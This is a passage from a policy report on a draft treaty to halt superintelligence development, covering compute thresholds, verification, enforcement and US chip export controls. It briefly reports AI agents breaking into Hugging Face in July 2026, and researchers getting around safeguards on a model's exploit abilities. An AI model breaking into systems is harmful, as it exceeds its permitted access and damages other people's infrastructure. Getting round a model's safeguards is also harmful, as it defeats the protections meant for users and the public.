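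10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) = 6.31 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 731 days

The cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about a week, the post-training limit in 73 days, and the ceiling in two years.

Better algorithms shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After one year of such progress, a cluster could reach in about 244 days the capability that initially required 10²⁴ FLOP. Hidden clusters that work together shorten the time further. This table assumes they share the work without loss.

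| Hidden clusters | Algorithms at the start | After one year of progress | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 731 days | 244 days | 81 days |
| 2 | 365 days | 122 days | 41 days |
| 10 | 73 days | 24 days | 8 days |

Real clusters would lose some efficiency, so the times for two and ten clusters are underestimates. Even so, Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that several unregistered clusters can together exceed the training ceiling.

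MIRI tightened the registration rule in April 2026 to make this harder. The new wording, in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of them might report it. The change protects less against a training run just over the ceiling, which would need far fewer sites.

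The coalition could lower the registration limit as algorithms improve, but not for long. To keep a lone cluster at two years, it would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. During the third year the limit would fall below one H100, and inspectors would have to look for individual machines. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

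Companies had already passed the ceiling dozens of times by 2025 without producing superintelligence, so it provides a margin of safety, though of unknown size. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds suggested that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, an amount of computation that one H100 could perform in about 27 hours. That figure is speculative, but if it were right, registering chips would achieve little.

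### Limits on research

Article VIII also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken the limits on computation. It covers training methods that would greatly raise capability or cut the computation needed, methods for spreading training over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The coalition would sort such work into "Controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "Banned" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

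Even imperfect restrictions could help. If they halved the current rate of progress, a lone cluster would need 244 days instead of 81 at the end of two years.

Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and admit American and Chinese auditors to some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. A large project would therefore be hard to staff in secret. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an entirely new approach to AI, and such a group would be much harder to find.

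The closest precedent for a ban on publishing AI methods is American nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, US law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. The courts have never settled whether this violates the First Amendment. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Such a ban would face the same challenge, and much of the relevant knowledge about AI is already public.

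### Which checks work today

Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor registered chips continuously, using cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. If they could not verify what a chip was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive arrangements, with more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

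The methods differ widely in how ready they are. The assessments below come mostly from Scher and colleagues.

| Check | Usable now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, heat and power use | Yes, above about 10,000 H100s | Small sites do not stand out |
| Sales records and site visits | Yes | A government can hide its own projects |
| Slow cables that allow use of a model but not training | Yes, with the training methods of 2025 | Newer methods need less data exchange |
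| Location tracking through chip software | Partly | Owners can refuse the update |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | No | Two to five years of development |
| Checking what existing models are doing | Unclear | Harder as models improve |

Secret training used to be harder because it was difficult to train a model on chips that were far apart, but this obstacle is weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, although nobody knows whether this method can keep up with the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that large companies also split training runs between data centres, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Satellites can still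 find sites this large, but inspectors would have to monitor the traffic between them as well as the machines inside.

The estimate for tamper-resistant chips dates from 2024, and lead author Aaron Scher and his colleagues had seen little progress a year later. They think engineers could refit existing chips in one to two years if governments had already located them. Until then, the draft depends on people with physical access. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

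A finished model can be dangerous without any further training. The draft treaty concentrates on training because its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance the creation of superintelligence through their own work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while they were running, so a coalition formed now would probably need stricter checks on the use of models than the draft contains.

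### The Executive Council and its inspectors

The coalition's political body, the Executive Council, would begin with two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, monitor the chips and propose changes to the thresholds. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years. The director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

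Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to admit the team within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Council would have to approve each request by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The host would also have to accept the individual inspectors, and no country would receive more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

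These vetoes resemble those under the Biological Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues partly offset them by letting the United States and China each verify compliance themselves, using satellites and other intelligence, and by giving both governments everything the technical body learns. Parties also promise to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Still, if American officials suspected an undeclared site in China, they would have to rely mainly on their own intelligence.

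An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It provided for an annual conference of all parties and a council of 15 states. The council could approve a challenge inspection by majority vote, so no state could have blocked an inspection of itself on its own. The later draft gives up this safeguard in return for a structure that the two leading powers might accept.

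### The phased start

The authors outline a gradual path to the agreement. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, for example that neither would be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other of large training runs. After that they would negotiate limits and test verification methods together. The dialogue the two countries agreed to in 2026 would be an early step on this path.

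Once the agreement was in force, authorities would register the largest clusters first. The times in this table use the same chip speed and utilisation as the calculation above.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registering all clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
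| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule leaves some clusters enough time to finish a forbidden run before their target dates. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need only about 2.3 days to reach the ceiling, and its target date is day 10. One of 500 would need about 23 days, and its target date is day 100. A cluster just above 1,000 would need almost 12 days, so it could not finish before its target date of day 10. The schedule also does not quite match the articles. Article V gives parties 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100s. The paper also warns that a staged start would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

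None of the fifteen articles sets a minimum number of states that must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

### Violations and withdrawal

A party that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII allows Protective Actions, which include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them on its own initiative, against members and non-members, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in emergencies, it must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat ends.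 It may not annex territory or use the action to overthrow a government.

The Council's decisions require consensus here too, so it could not formally condemn the United States or China without that country's consent. Enforcement between the two would depend on what each was prepared to do alone. A small state could expect a very high penalty (S in the compliance condition), while a nuclear power would face a threat that its rival might not dare to carry out.

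A state may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must move its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves, or destroy them under supervision. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The drafters found no withdrawal terms this demanding in older treaties. The clause addresses a weakness in the landmine treaty, which lets a departing state use its notice period to prepare.

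### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea

The draft's main model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble and Article I on the NPT and adopted the same bargain, under which members may use AI chips under supervision and non-members may not have them. The draft also provides for review conferences every three years, instead of the NPT's five.

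The IAEA's work shows that inspectors can watch an industry continuously. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Its inspectors can use instruments to detect the radiation that nuclear material gives off, an advantage that inspectors of AI development would lack.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993 the IAEA, acting on intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection to investigate undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended that decision the day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these did not stop the programme.

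Inspectors found the problem in North Korea and other states imposed sanctions, but North Korea valued the bomb more than it feared them. It also left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with its nuclear facilities and scientists in place. MIRI's withdrawal clause is a sensible response, but a government willing to defy sanctions might also refuse to give up its chips. Other states would then have to choose between using force and accepting the breach.

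Scher and colleagues mention several safeguards against withdrawal that states could set up in advance. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular licences from several countries, so that if a state left, its chips would soon become useless. Or members could keep important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would make withdrawal much harder than inspections alone would, but it would also give a rival power over computers on which a country's economy might depend.

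### States outside the coalition

A halt by the leading countries alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft obliges members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. A member would not have to join sanctions or an attack, but it could not obstruct them. Members also agree not to retaliate for a properly limited Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. Non-parties would not have agreed to this, so a non-party state whose data centre was bombed could treat the attack as an act of war.

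Non-parties would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need the coalition's permission to buy other modern chips. They could still rent the coalition's monitored chips over the internet, though members could end this too. MIRI adds other inducements, including technical help for poorer members and bans on importing AI services from non-parties. The import bans resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade measures and would protect members' companies from less regulated competitors.

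Since AI chips wear out and become obsolete within a few years, MIRI expects the chips held by non-party states to matter less over time. But algorithms can improve without new chips. Researchers might move to those states, and progress there would reduce the hardware a dangerous project needed. MIRI thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage. It also proposes barring members' citizens and companies by law from assisting banned research anywhere, and funding safer work for former AI developers.

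Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognize it as a state. The paper again uses the NPT as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Chip inspectors could work under similar terms.

### War, surveillance and concentrated power

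Article XII could start a war, which is the most serious danger in the draft. The article cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute when a state may strike first. A state could also attack on wrong evidence, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have. A hidden data centre might be no easier to confirm than those weapons were.

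Scher and colleagues reply that a government convinced that a rival was about to cause human extinction would act with or without a treaty. They argue that explicit rules strengthen deterrence, put other measures first and make abuse easier to recognise. This is persuasive if most governments share their view of the danger, but a government that did not would mainly see a threat to bomb its data centres. Their precedents include the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, in which both attackers were much stronger than their target.

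The authors accept that a government could abuse powers to track researchers, inspect computers and centralise AI infrastructure. To limit this risk, they propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency, and they note that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. That argument depends on superintelligence being achievable fairly soon. For someone who doubts this, the draft would create new police powers immediately to prevent a distant risk of tyranny.

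Power within the coalition would also be very unequal. The Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, without ratification by the other parties. The German or Brazilian parliament would be approving a text that the United States and China could later rewrite. In Putnam's terms, this would narrow the range of deals that other countries' legislatures would accept.

The authors argue that the arrangement is realistic because no agreement can work without the two countries that lead in AI, and because a small council can react quickly when the technology changes. Other powerful states could also join the council. But the earlier draft gave other states more say, and negotiators could combine the two versions by reserving emergency decisions for a small council and requiring all members to ratify amendments.

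The opposite objection is that the draft is too lenient, because it lets members keep their chips. A state that decided to break the treaty could therefore start training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring so that people could keep using today's AI. The 2026 proposal for inference-only chips would preserve much of that benefit and give a longer warning time, provided nobody could adapt the new chips for training.

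### Two other designs

In 2023, Andrea Miotti, now the head of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler approach, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. It also provides for whistleblower protection, emergency plans and new communication channels, and commits its members to avoiding an AI arms race. Members would negotiate an enforcement agency later, whereas MIRI's draft creates its inspecting body from the beginning.

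A short treaty of this kind would be easier to negotiate, and states might ratify it before they had settled every detail of inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of leaving verification until later. Like MIRI's ceiling, the cap would have to fall as algorithms improved. At the rate of progress assumed above, it would have to fall to a ninth of its original level after two years.

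Others would start with middle powers, meaning countries with economic weight that do not lead in AI. Their best leverage is the supply chain. Besides the Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese processors, AI chips need a special type of memory that comes mainly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. If these suppliers' governments acted together, they could demand limits on training in return for further deliveries, without waiting for the United States and China to trust each other.

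Withholding new chips would slow American and Chinese companies but not stop them, because they already have very large numbers of chips. The effect would grow as the old chips wore out, but that would take years. The suppliers also depend on the two powers. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and China is a major market for both. The United States could put heavy pressure on them before the chip shortage affected it much.

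A middle-power coalition might therefore work better as a first stage than as a substitute for a deal between the leading AI powers. Its members could start registering their own chips, training inspectors and testing verification methods straight away. A minimum participation clause like the Montreal Protocol's could delay their ban on large training runs until the United States and China had joined, so that members would not hold back their own companies while the leading powers continued.

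## Export controls on AI chips and models

The United States and several allies already restrict who can buy AI hardware, including hardware made in other countries. These export controls are the closest existing example of AI restrictions that governments enforce across borders. They are meant to keep an advantage over rivals, above all China, and do not limit how fast American companies develop AI. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US controls, describes its aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

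### Why a few countries can restrict the supply

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI processors. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply machines that coat, clean and etch silicon wafers, and American companies such as Applied Materials make other equipment that almost every advanced chip factory uses. A country that loses access to one of these steps needs years to replace it. Only a few governments control these steps, and most of them depend on the United States for their defence.

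That dependence affects how they bargain. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Europe gets less out of ASML's position than it could because it lacks a cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors.

China has leverage further up the supply chain. It is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. It suspended them for a year under a truce in which Washington also suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both governments have therefore treated export controls as concessions they can offer in negotiations.

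### The Dutch and Japanese controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still sell there, so American toolmakers risked losing business without China losing much. Washington pressed both governments to adopt similar restrictions, and the three countries reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023.

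Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands followed on 1 September with licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. These are one step below the company's extreme ultraviolet machines, its most advanced, which the Dutch government had kept out of China since 2019. Neither government named China in its rules.

The United States revised its equipment rules in October 2023, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch ones, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The revision also covered some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules had left out. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to those machines, so ASML applied for permission from The Hague instead of Washington. This restricted Dutch trade but gave the Netherlands back control of the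 decision. When the United States extended its reach over foreign-made equipment again that December, it exempted companies from some allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains.

The companies lost less at first than they had feared. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024, because Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of the machines they could still get. ASML said in January 2024 that the controls would affect 10 to 15% of its sales to China. Tokyo Electron's share of sales from China also rose, to more than 40%. The companies may lose more later if Chinese toolmakers use their protected home market to learn to make the machines that foreign companies can no longer sell there.

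For a pause, the timing matters more than the cost. Three friendly governments took about eight months to turn their understanding into law, and Chinese buyers used the delay to stock up.

### How the controls work

An exporter needs a licence from BIS for a controlled sale. Officials can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, and they presume refusal for the most sensitive destinations. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. In December 2024 it added 140 names, most of them Chinese, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

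American rules also cover some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over a foreign-made product if American technology, software or factory equipment directly produced it, even if the product has no American parts. Under the de minimis rule, it claims authority over foreign goods with more than a certain share of American content. The limit is normally 25%, but for some chipmaking equipment any American content is enough.

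Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so these rules can cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes for a Chinese customer. Foreign companies mostly obey because BIS could cut them off from the American technology they need.

BIS has also made chip factories check their customers. In late 2024 analysts found a component made by TSMC in a processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. In January 2025 BIS added checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they have specified evidence to the contrary. MIRI's draft treaty uses a similar presumption for training runs above its limits.

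After a sale, American officials can visit the buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be. These end-use checks need the host government's consent. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government kept blocking a check, the company would go onto a warning list after 60 days and could go onto the Entity List after another 60. China's commerce ministry then allowed more checks, and that December BIS took about 25 Chinese organisations off the warning list. American officials can therefore inspect goods inside China when Chinese companies have enough to lose. But BIS has had few people to carry out the checks. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

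Prosecutors handle the cases that the checks miss. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prison sentences may deter smugglers, but they don't pressure a foreign government that wants the chips.

### How many chips smugglers deliver

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because no customs record shows the total, so the center had to infer it from partial evidence such as reported deals. The estimate by Scher and colleagues of 100,000 to a million H100s covers all years up to 2025, so the two figures do not conflict.

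Whether this much smuggling matters depends on what the controls are for. A country trying to stay ahead can tolerate some smuggling as long as its rival gets fewer chips, at higher prices and with worse support. Even 140,000 chips is far fewer than Microsoft alone bought from Nvidia in 2024, according to one industry estimate.

A pause could not tolerate nearly as much. Even 10,000 chips, the lowest estimate, could reach the draft treaty's training ceiling in a little over a day if they were H100s in one data centre. Enforcing a treaty would therefore require finding chips after they had left the factory, and controls at the point of sale are bad at that.

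### Nvidia's lobbying and the H200

Nvidia has fought the controls in public and in private. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies and partners were exempt, most other countries could buy chips up to a national cap, and the rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" the same day, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It argued that the rule would stifle competition and waste America's lead. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

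The policy on sales to China changed several times in the following months. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump directly, and in July the administration agreed to allow the sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS changed its policy from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many of these chips as it sold in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test them first. Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked the first deliveries.

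Nvidia also had some success in Congress. In October 2025 the Senate voted to make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia opposed the measure, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December.

It is hard to know how much of this Nvidia achieved by itself, because Trump also wanted a trade truce with China and a share of the revenue, and Gulf governments he was courting disliked the Diffusion Rule.

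Huang mainly argues that controls hurt the United States. He says Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips. He also says that letting them buy from Nvidia will keep the world's developers writing software for American hardware.

Supporters reply that the American lead is largest in computing power. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that stricter controls would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". Some Chinese developers agree that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

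The blocked H200 deliveries weaken Huang's case, since they suggest that Beijing wants its own chip industry even when American chips are for sale. Still, each new export control gives Chinese companies another reason to help build that industry.

By November 2026, members of both parties had criticised Nvidia's Huang for supporting looser rules, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). He resigned that month amid a dispute over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said several agencies wanted to put the company on a list of suspected smugglers. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about it in May. These are only suspicions, but the Commerce Department, which licenses the chips, was now under pressure from Congress and other parts of the government.

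### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The controls had long left it unclear whether Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. An American rule of October 2023 banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention renting, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

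The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (15 November 2026) announced a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect four days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

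BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format it uses. For an H100 working in an 8-bit format:

1,980 × 8 = 15,840 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

At the speed and utilisation that MIRI assumes, 758 H100s would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The 758-chip limit suits a policy of slowing a competitor down, since a frontier model takes far more than 10²⁴ operations. It would be much too high for a treaty like MIRI's, at about 47 times the 16-chip threshold for registration.

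Other parts of the rule are closer to what a treaty would need. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can cover chips already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts renting its chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs an American licence, and data centres already doing so before the rule had 90 days to obtain one. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator cannot or will not identify those customers, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything.

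The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers based in the United States are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports giving the parties, destination, product, quantity and processing performance. The Commerce Department can act against countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This resembles the Montreal Protocol's pressure on countries outside the treaty, except that a single government decides which countries to penalise.

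The rule may not survive in court. BIS had previously told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. The law firm also sees signs of a split inside the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

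BIS maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal. WilmerHale explains that BIS applies the earlier rule where, for example, a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that BIS encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Companies that relied on the older advice may well challenge BIS's position.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document, ending the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. These were the two American measures that came closest to tracking advanced AI everywhere.

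### The June order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which was more widely available than the related Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was more sensitive because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. An American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on these abilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

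On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

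Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have power to block models with unacceptable risks.

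On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed, as conditions, to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if the company fails to do this or circumstances change.

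Mayer Brown's lawyers consider the order's legal basis new. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had concluded in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The episode shows that a government can end worldwide access to a frontier model with one letter, if the company is within its jurisdiction and keeps the model on its own servers. But the order only halted use of the model and left Anthropic free to train new ones, so a pause on development would need different powers.

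It also alarmed allies. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. If Europe responded by building frontier models, a later pause would have to cover more developers.

### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried to turn this network of suppliers into a coalition. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica to reduce allies' dependence on suppliers that might use that dependence as leverage. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and The Standard reports 26 signatories in all. Taiwan, whose factories matter most, has guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute.

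On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It also commits them to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories also want to cooperate in enforcing their own rules and to set up working groups, including one on spreading AI through important sectors of the economy.

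The declaration is not binding and has little to do with slowing AI. Its signatories promise each other "mutually beneficial access" to new technology.

Signing it did not exempt them from American controls. The data-centre rule, dated the same day, requires licences for Singapore. It also covers the United Arab Emirates, apart from some approved organisations, and will disrupt Israeli chip designers without existing American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States asked these governments to help protect the supply chain while treating some of them as places where chips might be diverted.

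The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China had launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July. It soon grew to 37 members, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries that now need American licences.

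Many governments don't want to choose between the two groups. The Standard notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both. Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration.

### Whether the controls could serve a treaty with China

A treaty that included China could use much of the existing export-control system, so governments would not have to invent these checks during a crisis. Chip factories already screen the companies that order from them, and exporters have to find out who will use a data centre. Monthly shipment reports contain much of the information that a register of chips would need.

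A treaty would have to apply these controls to everyone. The United States now restricts what others may do with its chips but not what its own companies do with them. Under a treaty, American laboratories would also need permission for large training runs, and Chinese inspectors would need access to records that the Bureau of Industry and Security now keeps confidential. American export law would not be enough for this, because it does not cover chips that stay in the country.

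The controls also cannot restrict the supply of chips that Chinese companies design and make at home, except by denying those companies tools and materials. Only the Chinese government could count those chips and limit their use. As Chinese production grows, American controls become less effective and a treaty depends more on China's cooperation, so Washington has a reason to negotiate while it still has something to offer.

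The United States could offer China licences for monitored chips in return for joining a treaty that limits training. The Montreal Protocol similarly had a fund that paid developing countries to join, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members peaceful nuclear technology. The United States has already weakened its own offer, because when it opened the way to H200 sales to China in January 2026, it asked for money but did not limit what the buyers could train. It would need to deliver the chips gradually, because it could not get them back if China left the treaty.

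The Wassenaar Arrangement is a precedent for bringing a former rival into a system of export controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and each member could veto another's exports. They dissolved CoCom in 1994, and two years later they and Russia were among the founders of Wassenaar, which coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology. Russia could join because the rivalry had eased, and the other members accepted weaker rules to include it. Members can no longer veto each other's sales, and each government decides for itself what to license. Wassenaar changes its control lists only by consensus, and Russia blocked many updates after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China has never been a member.

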